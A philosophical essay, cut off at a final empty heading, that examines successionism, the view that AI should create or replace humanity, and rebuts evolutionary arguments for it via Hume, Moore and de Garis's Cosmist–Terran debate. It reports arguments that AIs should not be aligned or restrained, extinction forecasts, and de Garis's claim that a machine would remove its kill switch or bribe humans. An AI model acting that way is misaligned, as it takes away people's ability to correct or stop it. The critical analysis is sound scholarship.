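# Creating superintelligence as humanity's purpose, and the case for preserving human civilization

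## What is proposed, and the distinctions the dispute needs

Some computer scientists, philosophers and technology entrepreneurs believe that humanity's highest purpose is to create a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Many people want superintelligence as a means, because it might cure diseases or make everyone rich, but these thinkers want it as an end. They think a universe with such a mind is better than one without it, whether or not the mind ever does anything for us, and some of them think this holds even if humans lose their power or die out along the way. Their opponents think that human lives and the continuation of human civilization have a value that no successor cancels.

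The dispute therefore involves two questions: whether creating a far superior intelligence is worth doing for its own sake, and what people may sacrifice for it. Someone can think a cathedral is worth building for its own sake and still refuse to demolish people's homes to make room for it.

The radical answer is usually called successionism, the view that AI should succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even if humans lose power or die out. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch chose the name "for lack of a better term" to describe a narrower attitude, that of foreseeing that machines will bring about human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting it. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel lists Google co-founder Larry Page, physicist Guillaume Verdon and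 AI market researcher Daniel Faggella as adherents of the broader view. Verdon founded a movement called effective accelerationism, and Faggella gathered sympathisers in New York in September 2025 to discuss a "worthy successor" to humanity. Critch guesses that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, would feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey, so it may not reflect the views of AI developers in general.

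### Creation, handover and replacement

On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" is a great success condition for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. The philosopher Émile P. Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk to mean that digital minds should replace our species. He may have meant that, but his sentence fits at least three very different proposals.

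One proposal is creation, in which people build a superintelligence and go on living beside it, with their own governments, children and plans. This doesn't require anyone to die or the machine to rule.

A handover gives AI systems positions of control while humans go on living and their interests still count. How much people give away depends on what control means, and writers on AI often leave the word undefined. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control comes at different levels, so someone can lose it at a low level and keep it at a higher one. They were writing about the danger of losing control, but their definition applies equally well to giving it away. Suppose a country lets an AI run its tax office while the voters still decide what the taxes are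 for. The voters have given up some control over how their goals are achieved, but they still set the goals. If the AI also decides what the taxes are for, they have given up much more, even if their lives go well afterwards. Defenders of handover think it might serve human interests better, but that leaves open who would have to agree to it.

In a replacement, humans cease to exist and artificial beings exist instead. This could happen without any killing, if one generation of humans had no children.

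Someone can consistently welcome the creation of new beings and refuse to let them replace existing ones. Suppose a couple with a ten-year-old son adopt a girl who turns out to be cleverer, kinder and happier than he is. They can be delighted with her, but they would refuse if the adoption agency offered to take the boy away and send a second child like her. Nina Panickssery, a critic of successionism, gives a harsher example in *Why I am not a successionist*, where she says she would not choose to have her relatives sterilised or killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

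An argument for creating superintelligence needs a further premise to become an argument for replacing humanity with it. That premise might be that humans and superior machines cannot share a world, or that machines would do more good with the land and energy humans use. Critch rejects any such premise; he sees no need to sacrifice humanity to develop AI. A successionist cannot answer him just by showing that superintelligence would be a wonderful thing to make.

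The proposals may not stay distinct in practice. Critch estimates a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, on top of a 35 percent chance that an early system escapes control and kills everyone. In the gradual case, he expects industries such as mining, construction and freight to automate until together they can sustain an economy without people, after which pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict causes human extinction. These are personal forecasts, but even if the chances were half as large, a handover that nobody intended as a replacement of humanity could still become one.

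One case is hard to classify as either replacement or change. Panickssery accepts an extremely gradual improvement of humanity in which each generation descends from the one before and has its endorsement, as humans descended from chimps in her example. She contrasts this with chimps who raise llamas for meat, until the llamas grow clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She would perhaps even accept a much faster version of the gradual process, run on computers, as long as every person in the chain really lived.

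Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the word "successionism" hides this territory. Many technologists reject succession by AI but still want posthumans to replace our biological species, so long as the posthumans are transformed humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. Torres regards that as an extinction programme too. Whether it counts as replacement depends on whether an uploaded mind is the original person or a copy of someone who has died. Someone who thinks it is a copy will see little difference between mass uploading and the llamas.

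Finally, proposing replacement means choosing a successor over a human future that people could have had. Panickssery agrees that if extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to leave a worthy successor behind. This is consistent with opposing replacement, because in that case there would be almost no human future to give up.

### The ethical terms

Most of the arguments turn on a handful of terms from moral philosophy.

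A being has *moral status* if its interests count morally for its own sake. Most people would say that a dog has moral status and a thermostat doesn't. Intelligence and moral status may not always occur together. A machine could prove theorems that no human can follow and still have no interests, in which case switching it off would not wrong it.

*Final value* is the value a thing has for its own sake rather than for what it produces. Most people think friendship has final value, whereas a banknote is valuable only for what it can buy. A thing can have final value without moral status. A great painting may have final value, for example, but it has no interests that anyone could harm.

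*Impersonal value* is goodness that counts equally no matter who has it or who judges it. If happiness has impersonal value, an hour of it counts the same in your daughter, a stranger or a machine. *Partiality* is giving extra weight to some beings because of one's relation to them. In a reply to her readers, Panickssery says that she values her family more than yours, and that it would be weird to tell you to value her family more too. Her reason is real, but it doesn't give an outsider grounds to favor her family over yours.

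According to the *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. An example with invented numbers helps show how this view affects the dispute. In one future, ten billion humans live, each at a welfare of 60 on some agreed scale, and nobody builds conscious machines. In the other, the present generation dies out peacefully, without children, and ten billion machines follow, each at a welfare of 90. Someone who compares only total impersonal value gets 600 billion for the humans and 900 billion for the machines, and so prefers the machines.

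Someone with a person-affecting view will not accept that the human future is worse than the machine future, because the happy machines never exist in the human future and so there is nobody for whom it is worse. The same reasoning applies to unborn humans, who cannot lose by a machine future in which they never exist. A defender of humanity who holds this view therefore has to base the case on what the last generation loses.

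### The grounds for creating a superior intelligence

People who want to create a superintelligence for its own sake give four kinds of reason, and they often give several at once.

Some appeal to the direction of evolution or of the cosmos. Verdon describes effective accelerationism as a "meta-religion" built on faith in the universe's drive toward ever more intelligent systems. Jan Kulveit, a critic who collects such statements in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes a longer version in which Verdon argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy, and that people should help the process along. Even if the physics is right, Verdon still needs a reason why people should push matter in the direction it is heading.

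Others appeal to the machines' welfare. According to Samuel, Faggella suggests that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity may not be its best carrier because AI could spread it much further and experience bliss beyond anything we can imagine. This argument relies on impersonal value and works only if the machines have moral status. A superintelligence that felt nothing could carry on the cosmic process Verdon describes, but it would have no value under this argument.

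The successionists Samuel met think AIs could become our moral superiors, and conclude that it would be wrong to restrain them or even to align them with human values. If the premise is true, it supports handover better than replacement, because superior moral knowledge is a reason to let AIs decide, and wise AIs might decide that humans should stay.

The remaining argument is that the machines would be our descendants. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our progeny, "mind children" built in our likeness. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. This argument relies on partiality toward kin, while the argument from welfare works only if such relations don't matter. Anyone who uses both has to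 explain why kinship with machines counts for so much more than kinship with other humans. Children also don't ordinarily need their parents to die. Critch, who has met people who think of AIs as humanity's children, says this idea does not by itself lead to sacrificing humanity, though some of them treat that as the natural conclusion.

Much of what people say for succession gives no reason to want it. Sutton has also called succession to AI "inevitable" and urged people not to resist it, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, but an inevitable outcome can still be bad. Critch lists several attitudes that would lead a person to tolerate human extinction, including selfishness, short-sightedness, hatred of humanity and love for an artificial partner. These attitudes explain conduct but don't show that a superintelligence would be good. Kulveit similarly argues that the people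 who build AI know the dangers but would like to be the heroes of their own story, and that successionism lets them be. One of his readers objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. The objection seems right. For most of the essay, Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true, and explaining why a belief spreads cannot settle that.

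### The grounds for preserving humanity

The defenders of humanity also disagree among themselves. Panickssery rests her case on partiality, and she concedes, as many of her allies would not, that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. So successionists who ask her why flesh should matter more than silicon are attacking a view she doesn't hold. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family, and she objects to philosophies that leave no room for that preference. She also calls the preference hardwired, which is a weaker point. One reader replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt people who oppose him, and he works hard to suppress it. She needs to explain why her preference deserves to survive reflection when that urge does not.

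A second line of defence appeals to the final value of what already exists. On this view, a language, a city or a way of life can give us reason to keep it, even if we could replace it with something better. Kulveit adds that because nobody fully understands consciousness, meaning or value, replacing humanity could permanently destroy things whose worth we have not yet grasped. This warning would lose force as our understanding improved, whereas the argument from final value does not depend on our ignorance.

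The third concerns people now alive, whose lives depend on a human future more than they may notice. People research diseases that will outlast them, plant slow-growing trees, and bring up children in the hope that the children will have children. Much of this would lose its point if nobody came after. Kulveit describes a milder form of the same loss, in which people grieve in advance at the thought that superior machines will make human agency and achievement irrelevant. Someone with a person-affecting view can count this loss because it falls on people who exist. The last generation in the invented example above might therefore die out less contentedly than described.

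The last objection rests on rights and consent. Kulveit argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to bring about succession against that wish are force and trickery. This objection concerns how the replacement would come about, so it stands even if the machines' lives would be far better than ours. If everybody freely agreed, it would lose most of its force, though someone who relies on final value would still object. Kulveit also claims that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all potential future humans and against what our ancestors would have wanted. That is harder to defend, since people who never exist can neither consent nor refuse. He allows that some future humanity, much wiser than the present one, might want to hand over after reflection.

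## Whether evolution can set a purpose: Huxley and Moore

People who treat superintelligence as the next stage of evolution are reviving a Victorian argument that because evolution has been going in a certain direction, people ought to help it continue. Sutton's stages of the universe and Verdon's appeal to thermodynamics are recent versions, but critics had found most of the argument's weak points by 1903.

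### Spencer's scale of conduct

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that religion was losing its authority over morals and that nothing had yet taken its place, so he set out to supply a scientific replacement in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He defines conduct as acts adjusted to ends, which lets him place animals and people on one scale. Near the bottom, a microscopic infusorian swims at random and survives only as long as it happens to find food and avoid predators. A cod does a little better, but it has to lay a million eggs for two to reach breeding age. An elephant finds food at a distance, defends itself with its tusks and warns the herd of danger.

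Spencer says that animals get more life as their conduct evolves. He measures the quantity of life by multiplying its length by its breadth, or the amount of activity in it, so a cuttlefish can have more life than an oyster that outlives it. In judging how evolved conduct is, he also considers what animals do for their young and to each other. A hawk can raise its brood only if many small birds die, so its conduct is imperfectly evolved even if it hunts well. He thinks conduct reaches its highest form in permanently peaceful societies, where people pursue their own ends without obstructing anyone else and help others achieve theirs.

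Spencer then looks at how people use the word "good". A good knife cuts well, a good mother looks after her children's health, and a good neighbour helps others to live fully. He argues that people praise conduct for achieving the same things that more evolved conduct achieves, and concludes that "good" is our name for relatively more evolved conduct.

He sees that this needs another assumption, because if life were a misery, conduct that produced more of it would be bad. So he adds that life brings more pleasure than pain, and claims that optimists and pessimists both judge life by whether it does.

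### T. H. Huxley's reply

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, thought Spencer had drawn the wrong lesson from Darwin. Their quarrel was partly political. *Jungle versus Garden*, a guide to Huxley's writings, traces it to an 1871 essay in which Huxley disagreed with Spencer's view that governments should leave human competition alone, as nature does with competition among animals.

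Huxley gave his fullest answer in an 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He accepts that our moral feelings evolved but points out that our immoral ones did too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Explaining how kindness and cruelty both evolved gives us no new reason to prefer kindness.

He also thinks the phrase "survival of the fittest" misleads people because "fittest" sounds like "best". Fitness depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled, he says, the fittest survivors might be lichens and diatoms, which are single-celled algae. Few people would call that an improvement on oak woods and humans, though natural selection would have worked as it does now.

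Huxley concludes that society makes moral progress by combating the struggle for existence, which he calls the cosmic process. Pushing rivals aside brings success in that struggle, but acting morally means restraining oneself and helping as many others as possible become fit to survive.

This conclusion drew two different replies. Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), feared that humanity would lose such a fight, since Huxley himself describes our natural instincts as the product of millions of years of training. Stephen's worry is about whether morality can win, so it doesn't challenge Huxley's claim about what is right. In 1898 the American philosopher John Dewey, in his own *Evolution and Ethics*, questioned whether there was a fight at all. Someone who weeds a garden, for example, uses one part of nature to change another. Huxley had partly conceded this in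 a note comparing morality to the governor of a steam engine, which checks the engine while being part of it.

Dewey is probably right that ethics belongs to nature, but this makes evolution less useful as a guide. If human choices are part of evolution, then a treaty banning superintelligence would be as much a product of evolution as a superintelligent machine. Telling people to follow evolution doesn't help them choose between the two.

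### The is–ought gap

Huxley's remark about the thief relies on an older point from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume observed that moral writers reason about what is the case and then switch to what ought to be, without explaining the change. This is–ought gap is logical, since no statement of what happens entails, by itself, what anyone should do. The following argument illustrates the point.

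1. Evolution has produced more and more intelligent beings.
2. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than any human.
3. Therefore, people ought to create a superintelligence.

Someone who accepts the first two statements and rejects the third may be mistaken, but she isn't contradicting herself. The word "ought" appears in the conclusion, and nothing in the premises leads to it. We could make the argument valid by adding the premise that people ought to bring about whatever comes next in evolution. But all the moral content would then be in that premise, and the history of life does nothing to establish it.

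Facts still matter to ethics despite the gap. If people ought to avoid causing needless pain, it matters a great deal whether fish can feel it. But a fact like that supports a moral conclusion only when combined with a moral premise.

### Moore's open question

A defender of Spencer might try to avoid the gap with a definition. "He is a bachelor" follows from "he is an unmarried man" because "bachelor" means "unmarried man". If "better" meant "more evolved", ethical conclusions would follow just as directly from facts about evolution.

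The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked all definitions of this kind in his *Principia Ethica* (1903). We can apply his reasoning, which philosophers call the open-question argument, to Spencer. If "good" meant "more evolved", the question "This is more evolved, but is it good?" would mean "This is more evolved, but is it more evolved?", and nobody who understood the words could doubt the answer. But people who understand the words can seriously doubt whether something more evolved is good, so the two expressions don't mean the same thing.

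In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of the book, Moore applies the argument to a subtler definition of the good as what we desire to desire. We can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing. If the definition were right, we would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, and Moore thinks we obviously have nothing so complicated in mind.

One standard objection is that the argument can show a difference between concepts but not between the properties they refer to. Chemists in the 1780s could seriously ask whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, even though it is, because "water" and "H₂O" express different concepts of the same substance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore needed to distinguish the concept of goodness from the property but did not. Another objection is that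 any informative definition, even a correct one, will leave a question that seems open. The argument still has defenders, and Shackel (2021) reconstructs it in a form meant to withstand some of the usual objections.

Even if Moore failed to prove that being good and being evolved are different properties, his argument shows that anyone who thinks they are the same must discover that they are and support the claim. Chemists could show that water is H₂O by splitting it and putting it back together, but Spencer offers no comparable support for equating the good with the evolved.

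In his second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore complains that Spencer argues at length that some conduct is more evolved, then announces that he has shown it to have "ethical sanction" without supplying the step between. Moore suspects that people miss the gap because they take survival to show superiority. He mocks contemporaries who thought that evolution had favoured the "higher races" over Native Americans, remarking that "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." The same remark would apply to a machine judged superior to us because it could displace us.

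Moore admits that Spencer often seems to hold a different view, that pleasure is the only ultimate good and evolution is merely the best way to get it. But the two views can conflict. Suppose a society could contain either 1,000 people whose lives are only just worth living, with a surplus of 1 unit of pleasure each, or 200 people with a surplus of 10 units each. The larger population has more life but only 1,000 units of pleasure, while the smaller has 2,000. If pleasure is all that matters, Spencer has to prefer the smaller population. If he prefers the larger one because life is worth living and there is more of it, he is treating the quantity of life as good in itself, and he needs an argument for that.

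### Two attempts to restore direction

Fifty years after T. H. Huxley's lecture, his grandson Julian, also a biologist, spoke in the same series, and a 1947 volume, *Evolution and ethics*, reprinted both lectures. Julian Huxley (1943), in *Evolutionary ethics*, argued that the conflict his grandfather saw between ethics and the cosmic process disappears if we extend the idea of evolution to include human history. He accepted that evolution runs in many directions, several of them dead ends, but he picked out one along which life has reached higher levels of organisation and gained new possibilities of action and experience. Only humans can now carry that line forward. He concluded that it is right to realise new possibilities in evolution, especially those that people value for their own sake, and that it is right to respect individuals and help them develop.

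The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad reviewed the lecture in the journal *Mind* in 1944. He argued that we can learn from facts about evolution what is possible and which means will work, but we can't learn from those facts alone that anything is good in itself. Julian Huxley's own wording supports Broad, because evolution also realised new possibilities when it produced the malaria parasite. Huxley excludes such cases by favouring possibilities that people value for their own sake, and by choosing one direction out of many. Both choices rely on a standard of value that he did not get from evolution. It may be a good standard, but he could have applied it without mentioning evolution. It would also be awkward for successionists, since it includes respect for human individuals.

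Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, argued that evolution has a destination. His superiors in the Church refused him permission to publish *The Phenomenon of Man*, so it appeared only in 1955, after his death. Teilhard proposed that consciousness increases as matter becomes more complex. Life spread over the Earth, and then human thought formed a further layer around it, which he called the noosphere. He expected that as people became more closely connected, this layer would converge on the Omega Point, a supreme unity of consciousness. He identified Omega with God, who he believed already exists and draws the world towards himself.

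The biologist Peter Medawar, reviewing the English translation in 1961, called the greater part of the book nonsense. It is very weak as biology, because natural selection has no known mechanism by which a future state could attract present organisms. But Moore's argument applies less to Teilhard than to Spencer. Moore says that the appeal to evolution is fallacious "apart from metaphysical presuppositions", and Teilhard has them. If a perfectly good God made the world in order to bring it to Omega, then helping it get there is plausibly right. But it would be right because God is good, and the fossils only help to show what God is doing. A secular successionist can't reach the same conclusion this way without the theology. The theology doesn't recommend replacing humanity either, since Teilhard insisted that union with Omega makes persons more fully themselves.

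### Whether evolution has a direction at all

It is also doubtful that evolution is heading anywhere, though the argument so far has granted that it is. A mutation spreads if its carriers leave more offspring in present conditions, and a form that leaves fewer offspring dies out even if its distant descendants would have flourished. Bodies therefore become simpler when animals with simpler bodies leave more offspring. Cave fish have repeatedly lost their eyes, and T. H. Huxley mentions *Lernaea*, a limbless, worm-like parasite that belongs to the same group as active animals with many limbs. Moore adds that the rise from lower to higher forms depended on conditions that happened to hold on Earth, and that under other conditions the same laws would have produced a decline.

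Biologists speak of purposes in a limited sense. A heart is for pumping blood, because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive and so explains why we have hearts. Building a successor can't be humanity's purpose in this sense, since none of our ancestors survived because of a machine their descendants would one day build. And even a real biological function wouldn't oblige anyone to fulfill it. Natural selection shaped people to have children, but few of us think a couple who decide not to are doing wrong.

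Still, the most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), explain this by a series of rare events in which things that used to reproduce separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells combined into complex ones, single cells evolved into animals and plants, and some solitary insects evolved to live in colonies. They also count human language, because the transitions often brought new ways of passing on information. They don't think evolution has a general tendency to increase complexity, and they insist that each transition must be explained by its advantages at the time. But once the parts depend on one another, it is hard for them to separate again, so complexity can build up.

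The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that maximum complexity could rise without even that much direction. Life began close to the lowest complexity a living thing can have. Lineages changing at random could become more complex but hardly any simpler, so over time some were bound to become much more complex.

Suppose, for example, that 16 lineages all start at level 1, the minimum for life. In each round, half of the lineages at every level move up one level and the other half move down, except that at level 1 the half that would move down stay where they are.

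| Round | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.19 |

The maximum rose in every round and the average more than doubled, though moves up were never more likely than moves down. Without the lower limit, the average would have stayed at 1. An observer at level 5 who traced her ancestry would see four steps up in a row, and might easily conclude that the process had been leading to her.

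If three-quarters of the lineages at each level move up in every round, then after four rounds about 11 percent are at level 1 and 32 percent are at level 5, compared with 38 percent and 6 percent in the undirected case. As the rounds continue, the bottom level empties. Life on Earth looks more like the undirected case, because bacteria are still by far the most numerous organisms, as Gould emphasised. A better test is whether lineages well above the limit go up more often than down. The palaeontologist Daniel McShea tested this in 1993 by comparing the backbones of ancestors and descendants in several groups of mammals, and found no general tendency towards greater complexity.

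Backbones are only one kind of complexity, and a symmetrical walk leaves out the ratchet that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry describe, so evolution may still have some direction, at least in a few lineages. But that direction would be a side effect of changes that were advantageous at each step, and both books reject the idea that evolution as a whole strives upwards.

### The missing premise

An argument from evolution to replacement needs a premise something like "people ought to bring about the next stage of evolution, even if that means sacrificing the present one." Moore describes three ways evolution could bear on ethics without fallacy, and each suggests a way to support such a premise.

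One argument appeals to evolution's record. A world with people in it seems better than a world with only bacteria, so perhaps what comes after people will be better still. Moore allows that evolution may have been progress, but says that this is an ethical judgement, which we make by comparing the results. It also doesn't follow that the later form is better in every respect. If people are an improvement on bacteria because they can feel, love and understand things, we should ask whether a superintelligence would do those things too, and once we know the answer, evolution's record gives us no further reason to think it would be better.

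Alternatively, being more evolved might be a sign of being better, as a fever is a sign of infection. Doctors could learn that fevers indicate infection only because they had other ways to identify infections. We would likewise need to know what is good before we could check whether more evolved things are better. Any correlation we found would come from living things, so it might not hold for a machine that engineers designed.

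Moore's remaining suggestion is that evolution can show what is attainable and how to attain it. That would help someone who already wanted to create a successor, but it gives nobody a reason to want one.

A successionist could instead say that growing complexity is valuable for its own sake, whether or not anyone enjoys it. This position is coherent, and neither Hume's point nor Moore's refutes it, but it needs its own argument. It also implies that a universe full of machinery, in which nothing ever felt anything, would get better as the machinery became more intricate. I suspect most people, including successionists, would lose interest in such a universe.

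Even this premise does not justify replacing people, because an Earth with both people and superintelligent machines would be more complex than one with only the machines. The history of life gives mixed evidence on whether older forms survive when more complex ones appear. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, but in the major evolutionary transitions the older units often survived inside the new ones. The mitochondria that power our cells, for example, descend from free-living bacteria. They are now very numerous, but they can no longer live or reproduce on their own.

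## De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in 1989, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis (1990) asked whether humanity has a moral duty to begin the next major phase of evolution. He called people who would answer yes Cosmists and people who would answer no Terras, later changed to Terrans. Cosmists would want to build machines far more intelligent than humans and let them evolve as they wished, while Terrans would want humans to remain the dominant species on Earth. De Garis appears to have been the first writer to present both cases together. He had a stake in the answer because he built what he called artificial brains for a living.

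He calls such a machine an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". He feared that AI researchers would repeat the mistake of the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about where their work might lead. He thought an artilect could be worse than an atomic bomb because a bomb has no intelligence and people control it.

The idea grew more violent over the next decade. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, summarised a magazine interview in which the Cosmists flee into space to build their machines and the Terrans pursue them. De Garis (2001) gave the fullest version in *The Artilect War*, a draft of the book he published in 2005.

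### How far a machine could exceed a brain

De Garis starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He reasons that if components kept shrinking until about 2020, a single atom could store one bit (a 0 or a 1). He assumes that each atom could flip in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and multiplies this flip rate by the number of atoms. For the brain, he counts synapses, the connections between neurons, and assumes that each handles about 10 bits a second.

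| | Components | Flips per component per second | Total flips per second | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ synapses | 10 | 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Apple-sized artilect | 10²⁴ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁹ | 10²³ |
| Asteroid-sized artilect | 10⁴⁰ atoms | 10¹⁵ | 10⁵⁵ | 10³⁹ |

On these figures, the asteroid would process as much in one second as 10³⁰ people would in 80-year lifetimes. De Garis later lowered his figure for the asteroid to 10⁵² in a conference paper that shares the book's title, *The Artilect War*. That is still 10³⁶ times his figure for the brain.

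Ordinary circuits could not run like this, because erasing a bit releases a little heat. At room temperature, an apple-sized machine that erased 10³⁹ bits a second would give off nearly 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, more than fifteen times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis therefore relies on reversible computing, which avoids erasing anything by keeping enough information to undo every step. In principle such a computer can produce as little heat as we like, but the known designs do so only by running slowly, and he needs every atom to flip a thousand trillion times a second. Chips also failed to reach one bit per atom by 2020. His numbers are best treated as a rough guide to what physics might allow.

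Even a machine that reached those figures might not be intelligent. De Garis himself says that the best supercomputers of his day came close to the brain's 10¹⁶ and were still far from intelligent by human standards. He expects neuroscience to supply the missing knowledge.

### Why nobody could guarantee its conduct

De Garis thinks engineers would have to evolve artilects because nobody could design anything so complex. In his own work he mutated neural circuits, tested them, kept the best and repeated the process, usually without trying to find out how the winners worked. An engineer can build things this way without understanding them, so she can't predict what they will do in a new situation. Testing an artilect before releasing it might itself be dangerous if the machine were as clever as a human. He doesn't trust a kill switch either. A clever machine that knew about the switch would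 have a reason to get rid of it, and it could bribe someone to help, perhaps with a cure for cancer.

The 1989 essay also raises a problem with machines that redesign themselves. Such a machine judges each change by its highest standards, but if it changes those standards, it has nothing higher to judge the change by. De Garis suggests that survival might be the only test left, as it is in biology. A machine that had passed that test might see humans as rivals for scarce materials. A built-in rule against harming people, like the ones in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, might not last, because the machine could change that too.

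This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could offer a guarantee, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely. A machine that cared about people would have a reason to avoid changes that might stop it caring, though it could still make such a change by mistake.

### The Cosmist case

De Garis ranks what he calls the "big picture" first among his reasons for building artilects. People live for about 80 years beside one ordinary star among some 200 billion in the galaxy, whereas an immortal artilect could explore the universe and come to understand it. His next reason is religious. He can't believe in the traditional faiths but feels the longing behind them, and he could believe in an artilect as a god and help to build it. He also thinks people have an inborn drive to go beyond what they have already done. He expects that once the whole world is rich, people will be bored and want a goal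 on this scale.

His remaining arguments are predictions. He expects companies and armies to keep improving their machines, whatever the public wants, because none of them can let a rival get ahead. Like Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable, this doesn't show that the outcome would be good. The drive to strive doesn't justify building artilects either, since people have also striven to conquer their neighbours. De Garis warns his readers that "can does not imply ought", and the same warning applies to his talk of the next rung of evolution because of the is–ought gap.

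De Garis is more persuasive when he tells a story about bacteria. An alien visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters all the bacteria so that nothing with more than one cell can ever evolve. There will be no plants, animals, people or Beethoven's Ninth. If that is a tragedy, he thinks, stopping at the human level would be one too, even though we can no more imagine what artilects would create than a mouse can study general relativity.

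Most of us would agree that the alien has done something terrible, though someone with a person-affecting view will find it hard to say why. But our choice differs from the alien's in two ways. Bacteria have no interests, so letting animals evolve and eat them wrongs nobody, whereas people have moral status, and artilects might kill them. The alien's choice is also permanent. If people decline to build artilects this century, their descendants can still build them later, perhaps when they know how to make them safe. A delay of a thousand years is negligible on the cosmic timescale that de Garis recommends. A Cosmist might reply that humanity could destroy itself before then, but that is a reason to take better care of humanity.

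### The Terran case and the Cyborgs

De Garis admits that he chose the labels to favour the Cosmists, but he tries to argue for the Terrans with equal passion. The Terrans mainly argue that artilects might exterminate us as casually as we swat mosquitoes. They add that nobody can calculate the risk, that the whole species is at stake, and that the only way to be sure of avoiding extermination is never to build the machines. He compares the Terrans to someone who shoots a burglar to stop him killing the family, and has them conclude that they would be justified in killing millions of Cosmists to save billions of people.

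The comparison doesn't support so much killing. You may shoot the burglar because he is attacking your family and nothing else will stop him. A researcher in a laboratory hasn't attacked anyone, and the police could stop her by taking away her computers.

The Terrans' stronger complaint is that the Cosmists are gambling with other people's lives. Even if the Cosmists moved to a distant planet, their artilects could come back. The complaint holds even if the danger is small and artilects would be wonderful. Suppose a donor promises a hospital a million dollars if a man points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger. If the man does it, he wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't go off.

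De Garis adds that living among alien minds would frighten billions of people, and that this fear would make their lives worse even if it were groundless. But most of his case for the Terrans would fail if someone could guarantee that artilects were friendly and familiar. His Terrans are proud of symphonies and the Moon landings, yet they say little about why human life should continue if something safe and superior could replace it.

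A third group, the Cyborgs, hope to escape the choice by gradually adding components to their brains until they become artilects themselves. De Garis replies that this would avoid a conflict only if everyone converted at the same rate, and many people would refuse to convert at all. That seems right. He also thinks little of the person would be left. By his figures, a few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry would outpace the brain around it by a factor of 10²³. He imagines a mother who has a speck of it added to her newborn's brain, and says she has in effect killed her baby and now has an "artilect in human disguise".

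This argument assumes that whatever does most of the processing determines who someone is. Much of your brain's work goes into seeing and moving, but that doesn't make your plans and affections a minor part of you. Whether the baby survives depends on what the new circuits do, but de Garis mainly describes their speed.

### The forecast of war

De Garis expects household robots to get smarter each year until an accident turns the public against them. Governments would then ban further progress, and the Cosmists would continue their work in secret, perhaps on an asteroid. In the conference paper, the Terrans strike first, before the machines become too strong to defeat. He predicts billions of deaths, and coined the word "gigadeath" for them.

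De Garis gets this number by extending a graph of deaths in major wars to the late twenty-first century. The graph rises from 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are very little evidence for a trend. The graph also omits China's Taiping Rebellion, which killed 20 million people or more in the 1850s and 1860s. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, although weapons have become far deadlier. De Garis also reports that when he asks his audiences to vote, 40 to 60 percent usually favour building artilects despite the risk. People who attend lectures on artilects may not be typical, and he suspects that most of humanity would side with the Terrans in a crisis.

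Even if we could reliably forecast whether there will be a war, we would not know which side is right. People have fought long wars over false doctrines, so a Cosmist army would not show that artilects are worth building. Even if no war came, it might still be wrong to risk everyone's life by building them. If building artilects would probably start a war, the expected deaths count equally against building them and against the Terrans' plan to attack.

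### What an artilect is worth

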